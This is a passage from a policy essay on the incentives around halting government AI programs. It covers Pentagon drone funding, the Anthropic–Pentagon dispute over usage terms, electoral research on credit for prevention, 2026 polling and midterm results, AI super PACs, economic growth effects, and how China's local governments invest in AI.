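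Only $1 billion of that was in the regular budget. The administration asked Congress to provide the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said this route suited one-time increases and gave the department more freedom over when to commit the money. The Republican senator Susan Collins called it a "terrible risk", according to Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026). The article listed DAWG first among the programs that stood to lose the most if reconciliation failed.

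By November it had probably failed. Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for it.

Lieutenant General Steven Marks, DAWG's director, had already told a defense industry conference that he did not know whether the full $53.6 billion would arrive. His greatest concern was getting nothing, because the group would then lose momentum, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). Marks pointed to Ukraine, the war with Iran, and the danger a $100,000 drone poses to a $2 billion ship. He seemed especially worried about his effort to standardize equipment. Special forces soldiers he had visited in Alabama were using six to eight drone systems in one exercise, each requiring different skills.

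Marks was asking for money, so he had reason to sound alarmed. Both appropriations committees proposed increasing DAWG's budget. In June, the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) proposed $1 billion, which matched the regular request and was more than four times what DAWG had in 2026. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* added $3 billion in regular funding. If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the request, DAWG would have about $4 billion, nearly 18 times its 2026 budget but only 7% of what the administration wanted.

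The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* explains why the committee preferred regular funding. Stopgap laws do not extend programs that Congress funded through reconciliation, and companies are less willing to build factories when they cannot count on orders the next year. The committee would move drone money into the regular budget, giving DAWG smaller but steadier funding that a later stopgap would extend.

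The F-35, an older program, was in the same situation. The administration had requested 32 aircraft in the regular budget and another 53, with related costs of $12.3 billion, through reconciliation. When reconciliation faltered, Senate appropriators moved $5.7 billion of F-35 money into the regular budget, enough for 25 more aircraft and some upgrades. They replaced nearly half of the money requested for the F-35 through reconciliation, compared with about 6% for DAWG.

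The comparison overstates the F-35's advantage, because DAWG had asked for more than it could easily have spent. DAWG's $3 billion would still be 13 times its 2026 budget. But the committee said it made the change for the F-35 because the program needs money every year. That argument is easier to make for an aircraft with a production line than for a group whose systems are still changing.

DAWG may also get a more permanent successor. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense policy bill includes a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command under a four-star officer, according to Breaking Defense (2026), though the committee describes the bill as "permitting" the command rather than requiring it. Marks, who runs DAWG, holds three stars and is also vice commander of Special Operations Command. A four-star officer with no other job would have more influence over the budget and more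 reason to defend it.

Senate appropriators would also spread the extra drone money across the military services, which could give each service a share to protect. It could also weaken DAWG if the services used the money for their own drones and ignored DAWG's common standards.

### Do software firms have districts?

An aircraft maker can show a member of Congress which local factory would lose work if a program ended. Palantir has much less to show because most of its costs are salaries for engineers, who tend to work in large cities where they could find other jobs. By Thorpe's reasoning, losing a defense contract matters least to politicians from those places. Software also needs few of the small parts suppliers that let Lockheed spread work across the country.

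Data centers bring some local construction jobs and tax revenue but employ few people once they are running. They also serve many customers besides the military, so halting one Pentagon program would rarely close a data center.

Drone makers are closer to the traditional model. Anduril, a private company that makes drones and other autonomous weapons, is building a large factory near Columbus, Ohio, and has promised more than 4,000 jobs there. A few more plants like that would give military AI the kind of local support that aircraft programs already have. Marks said all of DAWG's systems are classified, which for now limits how well its contractors can publicize the losses a cut would cause.

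The newer companies also lobby less than the established ones. In 2024 Lockheed reported spending about $13 million on federal lobbying and Palantir about $6 million, while OpenAI spent $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. These totals cover every issue the companies lobbied on, so they are weak evidence about any single program. Personal access may matter more for Palantir. Burger noted that Peter Thiel, its chairman, is very close to the vice president, though that is not evidence that the connection affected the Maven decision.

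New entrants still receive a small part of the Pentagon's money. Startups backed by venture capital received about 1% of its contract spending in 2023, according to common estimates. The 2027 bills list money for low-cost munitions from new companies separately. House appropriators would provide $836 million for these, compared with $10.6 billion for established missiles such as the Patriot and the Tomahawk. The Senate bill would give new entrants $1.9 billion of the $47.2 billion for munitions, or about 4%. Missiles are a different market from AI software, but the figures suggest that lawmakers want newer suppliers and still give most of the money to the old ones.

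Local jobs are a weaker obstacle to halting military AI software than to cancelling an aircraft. Officers who rely on Maven during a war may be a stronger obstacle. They can tell Congress that stopping it would endanger troops, which is harder for a member to dismiss than a contractor's complaint. But their support depends on the software being useful, so it would do little to protect research on future models they do not yet use.

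### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

A supplier can also withhold its technology. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's model, Claude, was already available on classified networks through Palantir, and the military came to use it with Maven.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. The company accepted most military work but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that attack without human involvement. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not decide how the military uses a legal tool.

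President Trump's February 27 order to stop using Anthropic's models gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a step normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. This threatened Anthropic's business with other defense contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified networks.

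The war with Iran began the next day. According to press reports, the military was still using Claude through Maven as it chose targets. The president had announced an end to the relationship, but commanders could not replace the model immediately.

Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order and the label. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

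Maven lost no support in the dispute. Ten days after Trump's order, Feinberg signed the memo making it a program of record. Much the same happened after Google left in 2018, when the Pentagon found other suppliers and the program grew. One company's refusal can delay the military and force it to retrain people on a different model, but it is unlikely to stop a program while competitors will accept the work.

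Palantir would be much harder to replace than Anthropic, because it provides the platform that the models fit into. Officers have learned to use its software, and the military has connected its data to it. If Palantir ever refused a use of Maven, the Pentagon might have to accept the limit for years or rebuild much of the system. Palantir's position will strengthen as the department makes Maven more central, though the company has shown no sign of wanting to restrict the program.

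## Electoral credit, electoral blame and AI

Members of Congress care about local contracts partly because they hope voters will reward them. Politicians have usually found it easier to win votes by starting programs than by stopping them, but public opinion on AI is unusual. By the November 2026 elections, most Americans thought the technology was developing too fast, and Democrats in more than 100 races were running ads against the tech industry. The most common themes were data centers, living costs and corruption, so the ads are better evidence that voters want limits on AI companies than that they want the companies' research halted.

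### Why a halt is hard to claim credit for

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew assumed that members of Congress care only about reelection and concluded that they would advertise their names, take popular positions and try to convince voters that they had personally caused some benefit. He called this last activity credit claiming. It works best when the benefit goes to a particular place or group and is small enough for voters to believe that one member arranged it, as with a grant to the local university. The Genesis Mission drew applicants from all 50 states, so it gives many members something to announce.

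Voters can see the layoffs, canceled grants and half-finished buildings that a halt causes, but not the harm it prevents. Suppose a president stops AI development, believing that another year of it carries a 10% chance of disaster. If that estimate is right, there is a 90% chance that no disaster would have happened anyway. Whether or not the halt prevented one, voters see the layoffs and no disaster, so an opponent can always tell them that the halt was unnecessary.

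A simple formula shows what a president who cared only about votes would do. Let p be the chance of a disaster before the next election, D the share of the vote that the disaster would cost, C the share that a halt would cost, and B the share that a halt would win from people who already want one. The president would halt if

pD + B > C.

Suppose, for illustration, that a halt would lose the president 3 points and a disaster would lose 15. If no voters already wanted a halt, the president would order one only if the chance of a disaster before the election were above 20%. If a halt also won 2 points from its supporters, that threshold would fall to about 7%. A disaster after the election would not affect the calculation, however bad it was. The decision therefore depends heavily on B, the votes available now for promising to stop.

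### Relief, prevention and press releases

The closest measurement of how voters treat prevention comes from research on natural disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared county votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with the federal disaster money each county received. The president's party gained votes where the government spent more on relief. It gained no detectable votes from spending on preparedness, although they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Over roughly the same period, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and about $200 million a year on preparedness.

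Healy and Malhotra blame shortsighted voters, but voters may reward relief more than prevention because relief is more visible. People who receive relief know it, while few notice a stronger levee. Sean Gailmard and John Patty offered another explanation in *Preventing Prevention* (2019). In their formal model, even fully rational voters withhold credit because they cannot tell whether the prevention was needed or merely served the politician's own interests. Voters would be even more suspicious of a halt to AI, because they have seen floods but never an AI catastrophe. However, far more people would notice a halt than would notice a levee.

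Ordinary federal spending also wins presidents some votes. *The Influence of Federal Spending on Presidential Elections*, by Douglas Kriner and Andrew Reeves (2012), found that in elections from 1988 to 2008 the president's party did better in counties where federal grants had grown. The effect was stronger in battleground states and in counties whose member of Congress belonged to the president's party. Liberals and moderates responded more than conservatives did. Earlier research had mostly found no such reward for members of Congress.

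This suggests that withdrawing grants could lose a president votes, but AI research grants are probably too small to have that effect. The main Genesis call was worth $293 million, while federal grants to state and local governments alone exceed $1 trillion a year. Most of the Genesis money also goes to laboratories and universities, and people who live near them may never hear of it.

Voters may hear of a government AI project if their representative tells them about it. *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote* (Justin Grimmer, Solomon Messing and Sean Westwood, 2012) combined a large collection of congressional press releases with experiments on how people respond to them. Announcements of spending built more support than other nonpartisan messages did. People responded more to the number of announcements than to the amount of money in them, so a member gains more from announcing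 ten small grants than one large one. That suits a program like the Genesis Mission, which has hundreds of projects. But a member who wants to halt AI programs can issue press releases just as easily, announcing bills, letters and hearings every week even if none of them stops a program.

### The missile gap and the moon

Supporters of continuing a program can appeal to the fear of falling behind a rival. The best-known American example is the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, US intelligence projected that the Soviets might have 500 long-range missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the country fall behind and made the charge part of his 1960 campaign against Vice President Richard Nixon.

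There was no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favor. Eisenhower doubted it existed, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy flights, but could not publish the evidence. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap. By September the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers. The Kennedy administration still went ahead with a large missile buildup.

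Kennedy won the popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points, so even a small effect, from the missile gap or almost anything else, could have decided the election. No study has isolated the missile gap's effect. The country was also in a recession, and Nixon later blamed much of his defeat on rising unemployment that October. The episode is better evidence about politicians than about voters, since it shows how an incumbent can struggle to answer a false charge of weakness when the evidence against it is secret.

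A president who halted AI could face a similar attack, because outsiders cannot easily check which country is ahead. In July 2026, more than a third of Americans already saw China as the world leader in AI, according to a Pew survey described in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026).

The Apollo program is a test of the idea that voters reward a government for winning a technological race. In May 1961, as Kennedy proposed landing on the moon, Gallup asked Americans whether they would spend an estimated $40 billion to do it. 33% said yes and 58% said no. The historian Roger Launius found in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (2003) that a majority doubted Apollo was worth its cost through most of the 1960s. The exception was a poll around the landing in July 1969, when only 53% thought it had been worth it.

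NASA's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first moon landing, at about $5.9 billion, or 4.4% of all federal spending. By 1969 it had fallen to about $4.2 billion, or 2.3%. The landing did not reverse the decline, and in 1970 NASA canceled the last three planned landings. The Democrats, who had started the program, lost the White House in November 1968, so Nixon, a Republican, telephoned the astronauts on the moon.

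Apollo offers little evidence that technological victories win votes. It also counts against the idea that unpopularity stops a program, because Congress funded the moon landing through years of lukewarm polls. A government AI program could survive the same way if its sponsors cared about it and its opponents voted on other issues.

### What Americans say about slowing down

Recent polls find more public support for restraint on AI than a politician would have expected from the disaster studies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults, which the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted in late September with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Asked about the speed of AI development in the United States, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to WGAU's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence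 is developing too fast* (2026). The share choosing "too fast" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

Respondents to the same survey rated how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important, and slightly fewer than half gave competing with China one of those ratings. Respondents could rate both goals highly, so these figures do not show which one they would give up.

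In a September Politico poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Yet respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and potentially fall behind, to reduce that risk. President Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize a lead over other countries.

Support also depends on the remedy. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Opposition is stronger when the question is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens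 Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes an October survey in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

Promising safety standards therefore seems to carry little political risk for candidates of either party. Promising a slowdown seems popular only if opponents don't bring up China. A complete halt has much less support. None of these polls measured whether people would still want a slowdown if it cost them money or raised unemployment.

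Neither party has persuaded the public that it would handle AI well. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Trump's handling of AI had 31% approval. Credit for restraint is therefore open to anyone who can credibly claim it.

### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes AI as a newly prominent issue, with candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and the utility bills that many people blame on data centers.

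Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democratic campaigns or their allies paid for messages about holding tech companies accountable. By some estimates, they spent $60 million on these messages. The group had found only two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep up the attack, but it reasonably argues that campaigns test messages before spending heavily on them, so many separate teams must have concluded that this one would help.

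Polling gives mixed evidence on whether it helped. Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that only 1% of voters in post-election polling named AI as what drove their vote, putting it last on the list (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor.

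Both figures could be right. A voter who cares most about prices would not name AI as the top issue, but might still call it a major factor if their electricity bill rose. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, similarly suggest that AI touched on issues that did decide votes, including the economy and anger about corruption. The 56% probably overstates AI's weight, though, because people can call every issue a major factor without having to rank them.

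The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to a surprise win in New Jersey's 2nd district. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, disagrees about the overall result, judging that AI did not decide votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

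Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost had a record of supporting rapid AI adoption. This is weak evidence that voters punished them for that support, because Newsweek rated the average Republican in Congress as pro-data-center and the average Democrat as skeptical. In a year when Republicans lost heavily, most of the losers would have been AI supporters even if no voter had thought about AI. A useful test would compare the share of AI supporters among the Republicans who lost with the share among those who kept their seats in similar districts.

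The local ballot measures are much better evidence, because voters were deciding only on data centers. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 contests. Voters passed 27 measures restricting or opposing data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review requirement. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes, according to Mills.

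Some of the measures were drastic, such as the ban on data centers that Edgewater, Florida, wrote into its city charter, according to a Semafor report that Merchant (2026) quotes in *A generative election*. The places that voted are probably not typical, since residents tend to organize a ballot measure where a project has already annoyed them. Still, results of 40 out of 41 give mayors and governors good reason to be seen resisting the next project.

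Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, who lost, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who won, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser who pointed out the shift, interpreted it as a response to public resistance, but he had not seen either campaign's private polling.

### What the campaign money bought

AI companies and their investors tried to shape these incentives through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation under a single national law. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, according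 to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million in support of Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Andrews had run ads calling her opponent "Data Center Darline". Most of the network's other general election money went to safe seats, which its candidates would have won anyway.

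Spending by the AI safety side did not guarantee a win. In June, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for the House. Leading the Future, the industry network, spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who finished second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network defeated Bores without getting a friendlier candidate.

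Safety and populist groups, which favor regulation, outspent pro-industry groups overall by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Gage. Two populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, set out to defeat 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted AI and cryptocurrency groups together and found that they were on the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races called. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

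These records depend heavily on which party each group supported. The election was a Democratic landslide, and Stan notes that most Republicans supported by either side of the AI fight lost in the closest races. The results therefore do not show that backing AI safety wins elections.

The industry's super PACs may still influence members they never spend money against, if those members fear that they might. Hashim expects members to fear these groups less now, which seems right. Leading the Future entered only one competitive general election race, by Hashim's count, and lost it to an opponent who turned its favorite issue into an insult. But it still has just over $20 million, and its donors can afford to give much more before 2028.

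### Seeking credit for a ban

In September, less than two months before the election, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. This is what Mayhew calls position taking, because a sponsor can gain support by being known to favor a popular measure, even if it does not pass. A sponsor whose bill fails also never has to answer for any harm it would have done.

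This solves the problem of the invisible benefit, at least for the sponsors. Voters who already fear superintelligence can reward Sanders and Casar now for trying to prevent it. Because the bill mentions superintelligence, it is also closer to public opinion than a halt to all AI would be. But its pause on advanced development goes further than many of those voters may realize, and an opponent could present it as stopping AI altogether.

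The personal rewards for backing the bill are unclear. Sanders does not face reelection until 2030, so conviction may explain the bill at least as well as the pursuit of votes. According to Reason magazine, Casar in November called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Narrowing the ban could attract more members of Congress and would focus it more directly on preventing an intelligence explosion.

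Other politicians are seeking credit for less drastic measures. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, claims that the elections showed support for AI guardrails and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). She and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have a bill on frontier AI. A month before the elections, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Hashim suspects that in early 2027 Congress will pass a law requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved, though Trump would have to sign it.

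Irwin, Hashim and Ford argue that voters will judge the Democrats in 2028 by whether AI policy has changed how they feel in their daily lives. Voters could notice lower electricity bills or protection from layoffs, but they would not notice that a rule had successfully prevented a dangerous training run. A party looking for credit therefore has reason to work on electricity bills and jobs first.

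### Growth, recessions and the next presidential election

A halt could also lose a president votes by hurting the economy. Companies have been spending enormous sums on chips, servers and buildings, and stopping that spending might slow growth just before an election.

Estimates of AI's contribution to US economic growth vary widely. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software made up only 4% of the US economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. He cautioned that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries make up for some of that growth. Early in 2026, Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put AI investment's contribution to growth in 2025 at basically zero.

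Imports explain much of the difference. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces. If a company spends $10 billion on servers, including $7 billion on imported parts, investment rises by $10 billion but GDP rises by only $3 billion. Furman's figure counts the whole $10 billion, while Goldman's subtracts the imports. Goldman's method is better for estimating what a halt would cost, because stopping the purchases would also stop the imports. It still leaves out any fall in share prices, which could make wealthy households spend less.

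The electoral effect of slower growth is better known. Ray Fair, an economist at Yale, has fitted an equation to presidential elections since 1916. He estimates that each percentage point of growth per person in the first nine months of an election year adds roughly two-thirds of a point to the vote share of the president's party. A halt that took 1.5 points off growth in those months would therefore lose the party about one point of the vote, and a halt that took off 0.2 points would lose it about 0.13. The equation is only a rough guide because it is based on fewer than 30 elections, but one point would have been more than enough to change the result in 1960.

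The electoral damage from a halt would depend heavily on its timing. Andrew Healy and Gabriel Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, found that voters intend to judge a president on the economy over the whole term but mostly respond to the election year, because that year is easier to recall. A halt in early 2027 that caused a short recession might therefore do little electoral damage by November 2028. The same halt in spring 2028 would do the most damage, because the recession would fall in the election year. Nobody can schedule when a dangerous capability arrives, so a president could face the decision in those months.

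During a halt to training more powerful AI models, companies could keep building data centers to serve the models they already have, but they might cut back if investors concluded that demand would grow more slowly. Tech stocks fell after the November elections on fears of a slower data center buildout, according to Irwin and colleagues, although no new law had passed. Goldman had warned that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned US data center capacity.

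### Where the incentives point

Local officials and governors now mostly have an incentive to favor restraint. Voters have rejected data centers in both Democratic and Republican areas, and a mayor who blocks one gives up construction work and tax revenue but few permanent jobs. The mayor also gets visible credit, because residents can see the empty site. Mamo warned against treating this as a national mandate, since some places want the development. A company blocked in one place can also build elsewhere, so local bans slow frontier AI only if enough places adopt them.

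Members of Congress have reasons to support safety standards, especially Democrats, who have campaigned on them. They have less reason to support a halt. A member can take a popular position by sponsoring one, but a member who votes for a halt that becomes law shares the blame for lost jobs. Members with a drone factory or large laboratory in their state or district can also criticize AI companies while defending the local program.

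The president has the strongest reason to continue AI programs, because the White House would get most of the blame from voters for a recession or for losing the lead to China. The party loyalists who worry most about falling behind are currently the president's own voters. A Democratic president after 2028 would face less pressure over China from the party's base but the same pressure over growth.

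This argument mostly does not apply to government AI programs. The public anger of 2026 was mainly about companies, bills and buildings, and a president could end the Genesis Mission without affecting any of them. Continuing the program therefore does a politician little electoral harm.

No published study has measured how many votes a government AI program wins. The Genesis Mission could in principle provide a test, because the Energy Department chose most of its projects from a large pool of proposals in July, four months before the November election. A researcher with the department's scores could compare support for incumbents around institutions that narrowly won an award with support around those that narrowly missed one. Such a study would probably not detect an effect, because most of the awards were too small and too recent when people voted.

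## China and the United Kingdom

China's leaders never face a competitive election, and a British government with a majority in Parliament can usually cancel a project without a vote. Each country therefore lacks some of the obstacles to halting AI programs that exist in the United States. But targets and career incentives encourage Chinese local officials to build more AI projects than the central government says it wants. In Britain, a new government shelved a national supercomputer within a month of taking office but restored it ten months later.

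### How China funds a priority

The Communist Party's leaders set the aims of each five-year plan. The State Council (China's cabinet) turns them into a detailed outline, and the national legislature approves it. The current plan runs from 2026 to 2030. Ministries, provinces and cities write their own matching plans. The five-year plan is not a budget, and local governments, which account for about 85% of the country's public spending, provide much of the money.

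China's annual budget gives a program's opponents almost no chance to stop it. The legislature votes on the budget in March, more than two months into the fiscal year, and has never rejected one. Until the vote, the budget law lets agencies continue basic spending at about the previous year's level, much like an American stopgap but without the risk of a shutdown. The leadership would have to order a halt.

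China's main program for spreading AI through the economy is "AI Plus". The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) calls for new AI devices and agents to reach a usage rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. These targets measure how widely people use AI, not how capable it is. Officials could probably meet them with existing models, so a halt limited to training more powerful ones would do little to set them back.

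Much of the investment goes through government guidance funds. A city puts in part of the capital and seeks the rest from state companies, banks and private investors. The fund then buys shares in firms in favored industries. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Ngor Luong, Zachary Arnold and Ben Murphy, 2021) counted 1,741 funds in early 2020. They aimed to raise 11 trillion yuan but had raised about 4.8 trillion, so their announced size greatly overstates the money available.

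A city that owns shares in AI firms has a financial reason to oppose a halt, because it would lose money if those firms failed. But the Chinese state has accepted such losses before. According to the Daily Star's *China backseat driving risks sending AI off course*, the government put billions of dollars into chosen chipmakers, many of which went bust. In January 2025 the State Council told officials not to judge a guidance fund by the loss on any single project, which should make failures easier to write off. It also barred local governments from setting up funds to lure companies from elsewhere.

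### Whether results earn promotion

Chinese officials' careers depend on the superiors who appoint them. A city's party secretary often stays only a few years, so a data center that opens within that time helps their career more than research that takes ten years to produce results. American politicians seek credit in much the same way, but from voters rather than superiors.

The best-known evidence that results earn promotion is *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), by Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou. They followed 254 provincial party secretaries and governors from 1979 to 1995 and found that those whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. When growth was one standard deviation above the average, the chance of promotion was about a third higher.

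Later researchers have challenged this finding. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, found no sign that growth helped officials gain higher rank in the party's Central Committee. Education, provincial revenue collection and ties to top leaders mattered more. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, found that growth mattered more in counties, at the bottom of the hierarchy, than in provinces. Michael Wiebe (2024) reexamined the studies of cities, the level in between, and found that their positive results did not hold up.

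None of these studies measured whether an AI project helps an official's career. Local officials may compete for such projects because they believe their superiors will notice, but the evidence for this belief is weak.

### Xi's question to the provinces

In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained to a meeting on urban development that local governments always proposed AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025). His concern was overcapacity, falling prices and friction with trading partners, not the dangers of AI.

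The provinces had partly been following instructions from the central government. Earlier that year, Xi had urged the Politburo, the party's top leaders, to push ahead with computing infrastructure under an overall plan, according to a translation by CSET. Analysts cited by Chinascope attributed the local investment to calls from the central government.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, first responded on August 1 by promising common standards for how local governments attract investment, according to Caixin's *China Acts to Stamp Out ‘Involution’ and Unfair Competition* (2025). At a briefing four weeks later, NDRC official Zhang Kailin vowed to avoid "disorderly competition" in AI, Fortune (2025) reported. The agency also said at the briefing that it would keep issuing vouchers that subsidize companies' computing costs, according to the South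 China Morning Post.

By the end of June 2026, China's AI computing capacity was 2.8 times what it had been a year earlier, according to 金融界's *国家发改委：十五五算力网将新增直接投资4万亿* (2026). The country had also begun using its first cluster of 100,000 domestically made AI chips. The NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, was still warning local governments not to rush into computing projects. But he also cited an outside estimate that the national computing network would bring 4 trillion yuan (well over $500 billion) of new direct investment by 2030, mostly from companies, according to 证券时报's *4万亿元，算力网建设，迎来明确信号* (2026).

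Xi's question clearly did not slow the national buildup, but it may have changed where the building happened. He objected to every province doing the same thing, and total capacity can grow while fewer provinces take part. Testing this properly would require figures for new projects and idle capacity in each province.

The central government's 2021 campaign against Bitcoin mining is better evidence of its power, because it wanted to eliminate the industry rather than coordinate it. Mining uses large halls of specialized computers, and several provinces had welcomed it because it bought their spare electricity. After the State Council called for a crackdown in May, those provinces ordered miners to close within weeks. Cambridge University estimated that China's share of world mining fell from about 44% in May to zero in July. By September it was back to about 22%, probably because miners had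 learned to hide. The central government had forced an abrupt but incomplete halt to a large computing industry. It would give up much more by stopping AI, because AI is one of the main aims of its plan.

### Police forces as customers

Local governments also buy AI to keep control. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether unrest in China leads the police to buy facial recognition, and whether the sales then help the firms innovate. They combined 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with records of about 3 million government contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition firms. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 contracts with these firms.

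Their basic equation compares each prefecture, an area usually made up of a city and its surroundings, with itself over time:

purchases next quarter = β × (unrest this quarter) + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls.

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, and the quarter effect removes national trends. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Based on the averages in the data, that is roughly one extra contract for every 27 episodes of unrest. The average prefecture had 2.4 episodes a quarter, so the effect is small except where unrest is widespread.

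Something else, such as a local boom, might have increased both unrest and purchases. To rule this out, Beraja and colleagues used local weather, which affects whether people gather, to isolate unrest that arose partly by chance. This gave larger estimates, of 0.35 to 0.38. But the method divides the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 random draws was 0.24, so the effect is probably closer to the first estimate.

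The technology also seems to have helped the police limit unrest. Weather that normally led to unrest led to less of it where security agencies had already bought more facial recognition. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect.

Beraja and colleagues measured innovation after each firm's first contract with a security agency in a prefecture that had just had above-median unrest. Two years later, the firm had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and its chance of exporting had roughly tripled. Some of the new software was for commercial customers, although the program that sorted products by customer was right only about 72% of the time. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that most of the products were small inventions.

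These findings suggest that some of China's demand for AI comes from agencies that would defend the technology for political reasons even if it made no money. These agencies would have less reason to resist a halt that let them keep their existing cameras and software. The data predate today's large language models, and the study did not examine whether security agencies now depend on them.

### A brake on paper

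On November 3, 2026, the NDRC promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and to create safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. China still has no national AI law, according to 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Jiang had made a similar promise in July, and the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 had both listed a draft AI law.

The November briefing was largely about growth. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (周, 2026) reported that officials expected the output of a group of emerging industries to double to more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, and that the government had launched 136 projects to put new technologies to use. Even the safety measures included lower compliance costs for companies and "sandboxes" where they could test AI with more room for error. Officials also said they would deepen AI Plus, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries*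 (2026).

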